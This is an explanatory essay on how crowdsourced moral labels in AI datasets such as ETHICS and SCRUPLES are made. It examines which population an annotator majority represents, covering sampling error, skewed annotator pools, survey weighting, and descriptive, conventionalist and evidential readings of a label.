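# Which Population's Majority Counts in Crowdsourced Moral Labels

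## What a majority moral label is and three things it can be taken to show

A crowdsourced moral label is a verdict, usually "wrong" or "not wrong", that researchers attach to a short description of an action after several people have judged it. AI developers train models to reproduce these verdicts and test models by counting how often their answers match the labels. The people who judge the actions, called annotators, are mostly crowdworkers, who are paid per task to do small jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. When annotators disagree about an item, researchers commonly keep the verdict that most of them chose, which is called the majority label.

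To make a majority moral label, someone writes an item, several annotators judge it, and researchers combine the votes. The researchers then apply an agreement filter, which drops items on which annotators agree too little. The resulting label is the majority judgment of a particular group, even though it looks like an answer key. Which group it should be depends on whether one takes the label to show what a population thinks, what is wrong by a community's norms, or what is probably wrong in fact.

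### How ETHICS got its labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four parts follow themes from moral theory (justice, duties, virtues and well-being), and the fifth covers commonsense morality. In each commonsense scenario, a first-person narrator describes something they did, and a model must predict whether, by commonsense moral judgment, the narrator clearly should not have done it. This part has about 21,000 short and long scenarios, and the short ones were labeled quite differently from the long ones.

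The short items, of which there are about 10,000, are each one or two sentences long. Mechanical Turk workers wrote them in spring 2020 as pairs of similarly worded scenarios. The narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario and nothing clearly wrong in the other, so a "not wrong" label in ETHICS covers everything short of clear wrongdoing. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers then judged each item, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them agreed.

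The instructions for writers set the standard as "common everyday, ordinary moral standards" and told them to imagine their relatives reading the scenarios and consider whether they would agree. That invites a norm report, an answer about what others judge or expect, alongside the worker's own judgment. The two can differ, since someone may see no harm in lying to a telemarketer and still predict that their family would disapprove.

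Instructions can also change how often annotators agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group judged whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and its members agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second group applied detailed guidelines for hate speech and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group had only a short definition and agreed 72.5% of the time. High agreement may come from a shared rule as easily as from a shared conviction, and readers can't tell which from a four-out-of-five vote.

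For the long items, Hendrycks and colleagues used Reddit votes instead of hiring annotators. They took about 11,000 stories, each one to six paragraphs long, from a forum where people describe a conflict and readers say whether the poster was in the wrong. For each comment that gave a clear verdict, they added its upvotes to that verdict's total. If downvotes pushed a total below zero, they set it to zero. They kept a story if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them were for the same verdict.

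Suppose two comments on a story blame the poster, with 90 and 25 upvotes, and a third defends the poster, with 4. The tally is 115 to 4, or 96.6%, so the story enters the dataset labelled "wrong". If the defence had drawn 7 upvotes, the share would have been 94.3%, too low for the story to be included. Only three people wrote verdicts. The other people only upvoted, and some may have upvoted more than one comment or chosen a comment because it was witty, so the 119 votes may not represent 119 people who judged the act.

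*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) draws on the same forum but counts each direct reply with a verdict as one vote, whatever its popularity, and keeps the full distribution of votes for each story. It contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments, with a median of eight per story. One popular comment can outweigh ten ignored ones in the ETHICS tally but counts as only one vote of eleven in SCRUPLES. The majority within a single forum therefore depends on whether researchers count the commenters or the votes their comments receive.

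ETHICS includes a separate set of about 1,000 long stories on which the forum split nearly evenly. The other items that survived the cleaning come with one label each. Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the data from before the cleaning, and the filter makes moral agreement look more common than it was among the items people first wrote.

### Target population, annotator pool and sample

Any claim based on majority moral labels involves three groups of people. The target population is the group the claim is about. The annotator pool is everyone the researchers could in practice have recruited. The sample is the few people who judged the item.

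For a short ETHICS item, the sample is five workers. The pool is roughly the English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who were taking Mechanical Turk tasks in the spring of 2020. The target depends on the claim someone makes about the data. "Mechanical Turk workers think this is wrong", "Americans think this is wrong" and "people think this is wrong" have three different targets, though each claim is based on the same five votes.

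Recruiting more annotators corrects a sample that differs from its pool by chance, but it doesn't help when the pool itself differs from the target population. For example, adding a thousand Mechanical Turk workers doesn't make the pool more representative of a different population. Röttger and colleagues therefore ask dataset makers who want to survey opinion to begin by establishing "a clear population of interest". They estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs on one item takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators from that population, far more than most datasets use.

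Practice still varies widely. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new labels for 500 ETHICS items, with three annotators per item from a pool of five, all from a broadly Central European background. They warn against treating the results as culturally representative. The survey behind Pew Research Center's *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets* is at the other extreme. It targeted India's adult population. Interviewers spoke face to face, in 17 languages, with 29,999 people chosen by a probability-based design, and the analysts weighted the answers to match the census. Making the pool nearly match the target for a large country takes this much work, but narrowing the target makes a match easier. Lourie and colleagues set out to predict whom "a given community" would consider in the wrong, and the commenters on that forum are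 the right pool for a claim about the people who comment there.

### Three readings of one label

Naming the target settles whom a claim is about but not what sort of claim it is, and people who use ETHICS labels have not settled that either. Hendrycks and colleagues say their models predict "widespread moral judgments", which is a matter of opinion research, but they also present the commonsense part as a test of knowledge of what should be rather than what is. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on situations, and included the commonsense items in its training data as "descriptive" norms. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that a machine built to give moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend.

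Researchers still use the ETHICS labels. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, scored nine language models' moral answers as correct when they matched these labels, which they call "benchmark-defined normative references". Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models matched their new majority labels on 91% to 94% of the commonsense items, but use the majority only as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

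*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) discusses the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered people's choices in imaginary car crashes. The paper points out that such data record a sociological fact, how some people responded on average, and that researchers then use this fact as a proxy for the morally correct answer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants that someone who denies objective moral facts may have good reason to measure social acceptability. It objects to researchers who measure acceptability and assume they have measured ethics. To keep the possible claims apart, suppose an item is labeled "wrong".

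On the descriptive reading, the label means that most members of some population judge the action wrong. It is mistaken if and only if most of them judge otherwise. The quality of their judgment does not matter, so if most members of a society approve of forced marriage, "not wrong" is the correct descriptive label for that society. For this reading, annotators must represent the target population and give their own judgments. Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for instructions that encourage annotators to give their own view. A team can read labels collected under such instructions in any of the three ways.

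The conventionalist reading takes the label to mean that the action *is* wrong, and that either a community's norms or its majority make it wrong. This is a form of relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgments is relative to "the traditions, convictions, or practices of a group of persons". If norms make an action wrong, the label is mistaken when the community's norms permit the action; if the majority makes it wrong, the label is mistaken when most members do not condemn it.

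The two versions also need different annotators. The majority version needs a representative sample of the community, as the descriptive reading does, but its conclusion is stronger because it is a moral verdict rather than a finding about opinion. The norm version needs people who know the community's norms, whether or not they share them or belong to the community. An anthropologist with years of fieldwork there might label better than a distracted member. A norm report is the right kind of answer here, although it is at best indirect evidence of the annotator's own opinion.

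On the evidential reading, whether an action is wrong does not depend on what the annotators think, and their votes are evidence of whether it is. This is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni describe as moral realism, on which "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of social norms or conventions. A label of "wrong" is mistaken if the action is not wrong, even if the vote was unanimous or the annotators were a perfectly representative sample of humanity. The annotators therefore need to be reliable judges. In the simplest model, reliability has two parts, competence and independence. Competence is a judge's probability of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, which must exceed one half for a vote to favour the truth. Independence means that, given the truth, one judge's errors do not predict another's. Belonging to a particular nation or forum matters only if it affects competence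 or independence.

The evidential reading also assumes more than the descriptive one. LaCroix and Luccioni list several philosophical positions on which there are no moral truths for the votes to be evidence of. Emotivists, for example, think moral claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false, and error theorists think all such claims are false. A report of what most Americans judge could still be accurate if either position were right.

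### Eating beef

In an invented example, five American annotators judge the item "I had a beef burger for lunch", and all five answer "not wrong". The item easily passes the filter.

The label is almost certainly right for American adults, since beef is everyday food in the United States, but it is doubtful for Hindus in India. Pew Research Center found that 72% of Indian Hindus say a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu, while 49% say so of a person who does not believe in God. Among Sikhs, 82% say that a person who eats beef cannot belong to their religion, as do 85% of Jains. But the question was about religious identity, not wrongness. A respondent might hold that eating beef disqualifies a Hindu and see nothing wrong with a Christian eating it. So the survey makes it likely that most Hindus would condemn the lunch if they took the narrator to be Hindu, but it is much weaker evidence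 of what they would answer otherwise.

The item does not mention who the narrator is or where the lunch took place, and on the conventionalist reading the correct label can depend on these details. If the narrator lives in Ohio, where local norms permit beef, eating it there is not wrong and the label is correct. If the same narrator ate it in a Hindu village whose norms forbid beef to everyone, the action would be wrong and the label mistaken. A conventionalist sees no contradiction here, because each verdict is true relative to its own community. The five Americans probably pictured surroundings like their own and judged the action by norms like Ohio's. Had the researchers specified the village, annotators in Ohio who knew its norms could have labelled the item correctly.

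On the evidential reading, the neighbours' beliefs no longer determine by themselves whether a lunch is wrong, though the Ohio lunch and the village lunch may still differ morally, for instance if it is wrong to offend one's neighbours. If killing cattle for food is in fact wrong because of what it does to the animals, and buying the burger makes the buyer complicit, then the label "not wrong" is false, even though the five votes reflect American opinion correctly and fit the norms of Ohio. More American votes would give stronger evidence of American opinion but would not make the label any truer. If there is instead nothing wrong with eating beef, the label is true and the village's majority is morally mistaken.

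Hendrycks and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by having ten Mechanical Turk workers in India judge each short item in the commonsense test set. The majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings, which would be errors on any reading. The three readings differ on the items that the Indian annotators understood but still labeled differently. A descriptive reader learns that the two groups of annotators disagree and has no reason to call either mistaken. For a conventionalist, both verdicts may be correct, each for its own community. Only the evidential reading implies that one of the two majorities is wrong about the act, and the match rate doesn't show which, though Hendrycks and colleagues report it as the Indian annotators' "accuracy".

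## Descriptive claims: what a sample of annotators shows about a named population

Read descriptively, a label of "wrong" is an abbreviated survey result. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to be able to name the population, explain how the respondents came to take part, quote the question and give the date.

The wording of the question and the date it was asked are easy to neglect. The ETHICS labels mark only clear wrongdoing, so asking the same people "Is this wrong?" could produce a different majority. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their items in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers judging "I threw a birthday party for forty guests" that spring would probably have been harsher than the same five a year earlier.

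Even the layout of a task can change the answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling works much like a web survey and shares its weaknesses. They cite an experiment in which labellers flagged more tweets as hateful or offensive when the two questions appeared on separate screens rather than on one. In another experiment, labellers flagged fewer tweets as the session went on. Effects like these could reverse a close majority. American polling firms that join their profession's Transparency Initiative agree to disclose question wording, question order, recruitment and weighting. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter want similar openness from people who build labelled datasets.

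### Chance error in a panel of five

Suppose 60% of a population would call an action wrong, and a researcher picks five members at random. The probability of exactly *k* "wrong" votes is C(5,*k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(5−*k*), where C(5,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. That gives 34.6% for three votes, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five, so the majority of the sample votes "wrong" 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the majority label matches the population's minority view, even though the sample was random and every annotator answered sincerely.

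A four-of-five filter helps less than one might hope. Four or five people say "wrong" 33.7% of the time, and four or five say "not wrong" 8.7% of the time. About 42% of such items therefore survive, and about a fifth of the survivors carry the minority's answer. The filter has lowered the error rate from 32% to 21% by throwing away more than half of the items. The same calculation for other splits shows where five votes are enough:

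| Share of the population on the majority side | Simple majority of five is right | Items that survive a four-of-five filter | Survivors with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 39% | 34% |
| 60% | 68% | 42% | 21% |
| 70% | 84% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% | 1% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The majority among five annotators usually matches the population's majority on lopsided questions, but much less reliably on close ones, and five votes are weak evidence of which kind of question it is. By the usual 95% standard, a four-to-one vote is compatible with anywhere from 28% to 99% of the population agreeing with the majority. Unanimity is stronger evidence, but five random members of an evenly split population will still all agree one time in sixteen.

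How much this matters for a whole dataset depends on the mix of items. If 900 of 1,000 candidate items have 95% of the population on one side and the other 100 have 60%, about 880 of the lopsided items and 42 of the close ones survive the filter. Nearly all the mistaken labels, about nine, are among the close items. They make up about 1% of the surviving dataset, which hardly matters to someone who wants a rough overall score for a model. But someone who cites one of the close items as proof of what most people think has about a one-in-five chance of getting the majority backwards. ETHICS probably has many lopsided items, since its makers steered writers away from divisive topics, but nobody can calculate the proportion without the votes from before the filter.

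Chance error shrinks as the panel grows. If 60% of the population holds a view, the majority of 25 randomly chosen annotators will match it 85% of the time, and the majority of about 65 will match it 95% of the time. If 55% hold the view, reaching 95% takes about 270 annotators.

### A larger sample from a skewed pool

All of this assumed that the annotators were random members of the population, but the annotator pool may contain too many people of one kind and too few of another. Survey researchers call this mismatch coverage error. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in research using online platform data, quotes a standard textbook as saying that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn", so a larger sample does not remove it. *balance* (2023), the documentation for a survey-weighting program, explains that sampling error, by contrast, falls to zero once the sample includes everyone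 on the list from which the researcher recruits.

Coverage error can reverse a majority. Suppose the target population consists of groups A and B, and that 70% of A but only 20% of B would call a certain action wrong. If 70% of the annotator pool belongs to A, the share of the pool that says "wrong" is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55%. If only 40% of the target population belongs to A, the population's share is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, so the pool's majority view is a minority view in the population.

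In this case, adding annotators makes the label more stable but also more likely to be mistaken. Five random members of the pool produce the label "wrong" 59% of the time, so they match the population's answer by luck 41% of the time. That falls to 16% with 101 annotators and about 1% with 501. A second team that recruits on the same platform will probably get the same result, which will look like confirmation.

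The 15-point error is the product of two gaps. Group A's share of the pool exceeds its share of the population by 30 points, and the groups' opinions differ by 50 points, so the error is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If either gap is zero, so is the error. A badly skewed pool can therefore give correct answers about stealing from a blind man's cup, where everyone agrees, and wrong answers about questions that divide A from B. Listing the ways in which crowdworkers differ from the public does not by itself discredit a label. The critic also has to give some reason to think that people who differ in those ways answer the item differently.

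Eckman, Plank and Kreuter put the same condition in terms of individuals. Selection bias arises when people's propensity to take part is correlated with their propensity to give a certain answer. They imagine a health insurance survey that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms, where insured people are easier to find. In their labelling example, a keen cyclist is both more willing to label photographs of blocked bike lanes and more likely to see a violation in them. Labels on moral items could be biased in the same way. The people who label "I rounded up my hours on the timesheet" live on piecework, and they might well judge it differently from people who employ others.

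### Weighting and the PAIR study

Pollsters rarely get a sample that matches the population, so they weight the answers. In the simplest method, post-stratification, the analyst sorts respondents into groups and gives each person a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example above, a member of A gets 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 and a member of B gets 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Suppose 49 of the 70 annotators from A and 6 of the 30 from B say "wrong". That is a majority of 55 out of 100 before weighting, but the weighted count is 49 × 0.57 + 6 × 2 = 40, which matches the population's true share.

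*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to training data. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) copies the annotations of underrepresented groups until the groups' proportions match the population's, instead of attaching weights.

They tested it by simulation, starting from 3,000 real tweets with 15 annotations each. For every tweet they took 12 of the annotations at random and computed the share that called it offensive. They then invented a population, half of it type A and half type B. A type A person was less likely than that share to call the tweet offensive, and a type B person more likely, by a margin that the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. From simulated annotators they built four datasets:

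- a representative one, with six A and six B annotations per tweet;
- a skewed one with six A and three B;
- a more skewed one with nine A and three B;
- an adjusted one, which took the six-and-three dataset and copied each B annotation once.

The copying can change a majority label. If one A annotator and all three B annotators call a tweet offensive, the tweet has four offensive votes out of nine before the copying, which is not a majority, and seven out of twelve after it, which is.

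Eckman, Ma and colleagues then trained a text classifier on each dataset and measured its calibration and F1. Calibration here was the average distance between the classifier's predicted probability and the true share of annotators who called the tweet offensive. F1 is a common accuracy measure for yes-or-no predictions. For offensive language, the classifiers trained on skewed data were worse calibrated, and the gap widened as the two types diverged. The classifier trained on adjusted data stayed close to the one trained on representative data. F1 hardly differed among the four classifiers.

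The F1 result matters for majority labels because a benchmark that counts matches with a single label per item also uses a yes-or-no score. A developer could therefore train a model on a lopsided pool of annotators and see little sign of it in its benchmark score.

For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying improved neither score. Eckman, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rarity, and they saw signs of improvement on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labeled hateful. The offensive-language result is encouraging, but the simulation was close to a best case. Type membership was the only source of difference between annotators, and the researchers knew everyone's type because they had assigned it.

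### What weighting cannot repair

Researchers often do not ask annotators which groups they belong to. The documentation for ETHICS says the dataset does not identify subpopulations, for instance by age or gender. The original votes are also gone, so nobody can now reweight the short items to match any population.

Weighting also fails for a group that is missing from the pool, because there are no responses to weight. The analyst can merge the missing group with a neighbouring one, but that assumes the two judge alike, which may itself be in doubt. With small panels, a group can be in the pool but absent from the panels for some items. If 30% of the pool belongs to group B, 17% of random panels of five contain no one from B. *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a method for telling real group disagreement from careless answers, simulated minorities of 10% to 50% with between three and fifteen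 annotators per item. The smaller the minority, the more annotations the method needed to recover its opinion. A random panel of three has no members of a 10% minority 73% of the time, and a panel of fifteen has none 21% of the time.

Weighting can also fail, less visibly, because of traits that nobody measured. It assumes that the members of a group who became annotators judge like the members who did not. In the example of groups A and B, if the few members of B who do crowdwork are untypical, and 45% of them say "wrong" instead of 20%, the same weights give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 55%, so the sample's majority again differs from the population's. If these crowdworkers differ from the rest of B in religion, for example, weighting by age, sex and income will correct the error only to the extent that those traits correlate with religion. Some crowdworkers also give false answers about themselves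 to protect their privacy, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note, and the weights are then based on false data.

Good opinion surveys share part of this problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports cumulative response rates of 3%, 5% and 7% for three American surveys that recruited by home address. Most of the people chosen never answered, and the analysts relied on weights to compensate. The advantage of such surveys over a crowdwork platform is that they start from a list of nearly every household, so almost everyone has some chance of being invited.

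Sometimes a researcher can correct the two losses separately. Facebook did this for a COVID-19 symptom survey of its users, according to the *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (2020). It adjusted first for the users who did not respond and then for the difference between its users and the general public. Facebook could take the first step because it held data on the users who had ignored the invitation. A researcher who posts a task on Mechanical Turk sees only the workers who accepted it.

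Someone also has to decide which population the weights should match. The same 100 votes from groups A and B yield 40% for a population that is two-fifths A and 60% for one that is four-fifths A. In a lecture, Eckman (2025) listed "What population do we weight to?" among the questions that need more research. *Position* had left open whether the relevant population is the people who use a model or the people it affects. Statistics can't settle that, because the formula takes the population's shares as given.

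### One's own judgment and a report about others

The annotators discussed so far answered for themselves, but some dataset makers ask for norm reports, which are judgments about what a typical or reasonable person would say. In the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to take the perspective of "a typical person from the US" and rank scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The qualification test told workers to set aside their private preferences. In the justice part, a reason for treating someone differently counted as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it.

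If most of a random sample of Americans say that an action is wrong, that is evidence that most Americans judge it wrong. Norm reports, in which respondents say whether the average American would call the action wrong, are instead evidence of what Americans believe about one another. These reports are evidence of what most Americans judge wrong only if people know their compatriots' views well, and they may not. Suppose 40% of a town disapprove of divorce but 70% assume that their neighbours do. A researcher who asks residents for the typical resident's view will label divorce "wrong" there, and a larger sample will make the same result more likely.

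In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of online comments, often toxic, that were alike except for the group they mentioned, such as men in one and women in the other. The workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and then predicted the average American's answer. Each worker judged 20 pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair. Lerner and colleagues had chosen these pairs because they had divided earlier annotators.

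Annotators' own views matched their predictions of the average American's view between 73% of the time, for LGBTQ+ annotators, and 90% of the time, for annotators over 67. A high match rate doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because someone who assumes that everyone thinks as they do would score 100%. Lerner and colleagues found that annotators aged 38 and over had lower odds than younger annotators of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments themselves (odds ratio 0.85), but higher odds of predicting that the average American would accept it (1.27). A researcher who had asked only about the average American would therefore have got the direction of the age gap in personal opinion wrong.

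The predictions also varied less than the opinions. On the median pair, the chance that two randomly drawn answers differed was 56% for personal opinions and 48% for predictions. If this holds for moral items too, more items will pass an agreement filter when annotators predict typical people's answers than when they give their own, and the extra agreement will come from shared beliefs about the public. Lerner and colleagues concede that "average American" is vague and that they did not test whether another wording would change the results.

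Norm reports have the practical advantage that outsiders can give them. A Canadian annotating ETHICS may know quite well what Americans enjoy. But the Canadian's label is then a prediction of American opinion, and researchers should check it against Americans' own answers before presenting it as a finding about Americans.

### Whether a small sample can be enough

Röttger and colleagues treat annotation that invites personal views as a very detailed survey, so they call for a stated population and dozens or more of its members to label every item. Some of the projects they cite meet the first requirement by choosing a narrow population. For example, one team had women journalists label harassment aimed at women journalists. Another project focused on the second requirement and collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

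Röttger and colleagues also object to reducing the answers to one label, since a survey of beliefs that reports only the most common answer discards most of its data. A majority label does lose information, because it can't distinguish 51% agreement from 99%, but it can still correctly express a meaningful claim, "Most people in P judge X wrong." When annotators disagree, the votes alone don't show whether they hold different beliefs or some of them misread the text.

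The arithmetic of small panels supports them for a single contested item, and the custom of using few annotators has no better justification. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual three to five labels per item to research on training models, which did not aim to measure opinion or evaluate finished systems.

Small panels can be enough when the researcher already knows that close items are rare. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 candidate items are lopsided. If five random members of the population vote on each item, about 705 of the 1,000 will get a unanimous vote, and only about one of those 705 will be unanimous for the minority's answer. When nobody knows how common close items are, a researcher could estimate it by having 100 annotators label each of 50 randomly chosen items.

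Small panels can also support claims about many items together. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that developers usually want a model to learn patterns, so it matters more that labels reflect the population across all items than on each one. Simulations by Pandita and colleagues give this some support. They compared two artificial models, one that answered exactly as the human raters would and one that answered with added noise, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. On a dataset of texts that raters from 21 countries had judged for offensiveness, scoring by the most common answer took 2,500 ratings and worked best with two per text, while scoring by the full spread of answers took only 1,000 ratings but worked best with 140 per text. One or two raters per item can therefore be an efficient way to rank models, but the researcher learns almost nothing about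 what people think of any particular text.

These simulations treated each rating as an independent draw, but in practice the same worker rates hundreds of items and tends to be harsh or lenient throughout. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item on one error measure rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of possibly toxic comments. Repeated raters also make averages less precise. Five votes on each of 2,000 items would estimate the average share of "wrong" answers to within a percentage point if 10,000 different people cast them, but the estimate is less precise if 50 workers cast them all, because it then depends on how harsh or lenient those 50 people are.

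Determining whether an item divides one group from another takes more than five annotators but perhaps not hundreds. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 annotators per item give a reasonably reliable estimate of how much annotator groups disagree, and that adding more improves it little.

A fixed budget therefore means choosing between measuring a few items well and measuring many roughly. If each of the 641 annotators labelled all 15 texts, they supplied 9,615 labels, enough to estimate with some confidence how the population they represent divides on each text. The same number of labels would cover 1,923 texts at five labels each, but for any text that splits the population 60 to 40, the majority label would be wrong about a third of the time.

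## Who the annotators of moral datasets are

Weighting a sample, or judging whether a pool fits a target population, requires knowing who the annotators were. The published information about annotators of moral datasets ranges from a detailed breakdown to only the name of a platform.

The fullest accounts of annotators come from two datasets. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang et al., 2020) had Mechanical Turk workers read one-sentence situations and write rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also marked how bad each action was and how many people would probably agree with the rule. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras et al., 2020) gave workers some of these rules as prompts for short stories in which a character can reach a goal by following the rule or by breaking it. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu et al., 2022) collected similar rules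 about chatbots' replies to questions.

Two newer datasets show current practice. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, in which participants from Prolific, a platform for research studies, chose between two courses of action in moral dilemmas. For *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers looked at a picture and rated, from 1 to 5, how morally acceptable several actions would be in that setting. The table lists both alongside ETHICS and SCRUPLES. Besides its Reddit stories, SCRUPLES has 10,000 pairs of actions for which Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical of the two.

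| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Country | Ethnicity, age and education | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short commonsense items | Mechanical Turk workers, five per item | US, Canada, Great Britain | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| SCRUPLES | Reddit commenters; at least five Mechanical Turk workers per pair of actions | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 Mechanical Turk workers | 94% had spent ten or more years in the US | 89% white, 7% Black; 85% aged 21–49; 44% with a bachelor's degree | Inferred from state of residence |
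| Moral Stories | 130 Mechanical Turk workers | 98.5% US | 77% white, 6% Black; 82% aged 21–49; 53% with a bachelor's or graduate degree | Not recorded |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 186 Mechanical Turk workers | US | General studies of the platform cited instead | 25% conservative-leaning |
| UniMoral | Up to 113 Prolific participants in each of six languages | Many; the paper maps nationalities | Demographic questions asked | Moral and cultural values measured by questionnaire |
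| MM-SCALE | Mechanical Turk workers, three per scenario | US and UK | Optional questions; described as varied | Described as varied |

The meaning of a published figure can change when another paper repeats it. Forbes and colleagues reported that 94% of their workers had spent ten or more years in the United States. Emelin and colleagues repeated this as 94% who "resided in the US", which is a different fact. Someone who grew up in Texas and moved to Berlin would count only towards the first figure, while a student who arrived in Texas last year would count only towards the second.

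### The pools beside the American population

In the 2020 census, 62% of US residents were white and of no other race, compared with 89% of the Social Chemistry workers and 77% of the Moral Stories writers. The gap for Hispanic Americans is wider. Three of the 130 Moral Stories writers described themselves as Hispanic, alone or in combination with another group, while a random sample of 130 American adults would include more than twenty. The census worded its questions differently, asking about Hispanic origin separately from race, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

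The Moral Stories writers were also better educated than the public. Of the writers, 53% had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 38% of Americans aged 25 and over at the time. Only 6% of the writers were in their sixties and none were older, while people aged 65 and over made up more than a fifth of American adults. One contributor gave an age under 18. The pool was 49% women and 48% men.

Despite their education, about two in five workers in both datasets called themselves working class. This fits the broader profile of Mechanical Turk workers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) summarises a study by Levay and co-authors (2016), which found that Mechanical Turk samples have lower incomes, more education, a smaller non-white share and a lower average age than the US population, and over-represent Democrats and liberals. Fraser and colleagues judged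 the demographics that dataset makers had published to be consistent with this profile, but they did not check the political part because they had no figures on workers' politics for any of the five datasets behind Delphi.

Ziems and colleagues asked their workers about politics and describe the pool as "primarily liberal", with a quarter leaning conservative. In Gallup's 2021 polls, 36% of American adults called themselves conservative and 25% liberal. The workers also filled in a short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberal-leaning workers put care and fairness above the rest, while conservative-leaning workers weighed the five more evenly, which is consistent with earlier psychological research. This is some reason to expect the political skew to affect moral labels in particular,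 though it doesn't show how many majority labels would change without it.

Forbes and colleagues used a simpler measure of politics. They scored each worker on a five-point scale based on how the worker's state had voted in the last four national elections. A Republican in Los Angeles therefore counts as fully Democratic, although about six million Californians voted for Donald Trump in 2020. The score may be adequate for a rough correlation, but it can't show what share of the 137 workers were conservative. Crowdworkers in conservative states may be liberals, and if so the scores would make the pool look more balanced than it was.

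Ziems and colleagues cite general studies of Mechanical Turk for traits they did not ask about. One study, from 2018, found that American workers on the platform were most likely to be male, in their early twenties or thirties, and married with at least one child. The Social Chemistry workers came from the same platform, but 55% were women, only 35% were married and 63% had no children. The workers who take a particular task, pass its tests and keep working on it can be quite different from the platform's workers as a whole, and researchers can only find out by asking them.

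### Variety and representativeness in the newer datasets

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their pool is limited to two countries but argue that it "still captures meaningful diversity", since the annotators vary in age, gender, education, political orientation and region. This variety is useful, but it doesn't make the pool representative. A pool that is 80% liberal and 20% conservative is politically varied, but its majority label will nearly always follow the liberals where the two groups disagree. Readers need to know the proportion of each group to compare the pool with American or British adults.

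UniMoral has a much wider reach, with answers in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Kumar and Jurgens opened the studies at different hours to recruit people in regions where each language is common. They also gave every participant two questionnaires, on moral foundations and on cultural values such as individualism. Researchers can use the scores to see whether people with different values chose differently, which they can't do with the votes behind ETHICS.

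The pools are still small and self-selected. Speakers of one language can come from many countries, and 113 Spanish speakers spread evenly over the twenty or so countries where Spanish is an official language would come to five or six people per country. Many of the hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers have no reason to be on a British research platform, and those who are on it are probably more comfortable online and in English than most. Kumar and Jurgens concede that the data reflect "those who choose to participate on this platform". They report that Hindi and Arabic speakers give more weight to sacred values than the other groups do, but it is safest to apply this finding only to Hindi and Arabic speakers on Prolific.

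A language model generated some of the scenarios from dilemmas in the psychological literature, and others came from Reddit. Software translated the English versions into the other five languages, and people then checked the results. Participants in six languages therefore answered questions that had mostly been framed in English. This limits what the sample could reveal, though it isn't a fault in the sampling. For example, a dilemma that troubles people in Lucknow but never occurs to anyone on Reddit would not come up.

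### How a pool narrows

Annotators need an account on the platform, an internet connection and enough free hours to make the work worthwhile. Dataset makers then restrict the task to certain countries, and the language of the items excludes some workers too. Both restrictions are reasonable if the target population is English speakers in those countries. Forbes and colleagues describe their target in roughly this way, as English-speaking cultures within North America.

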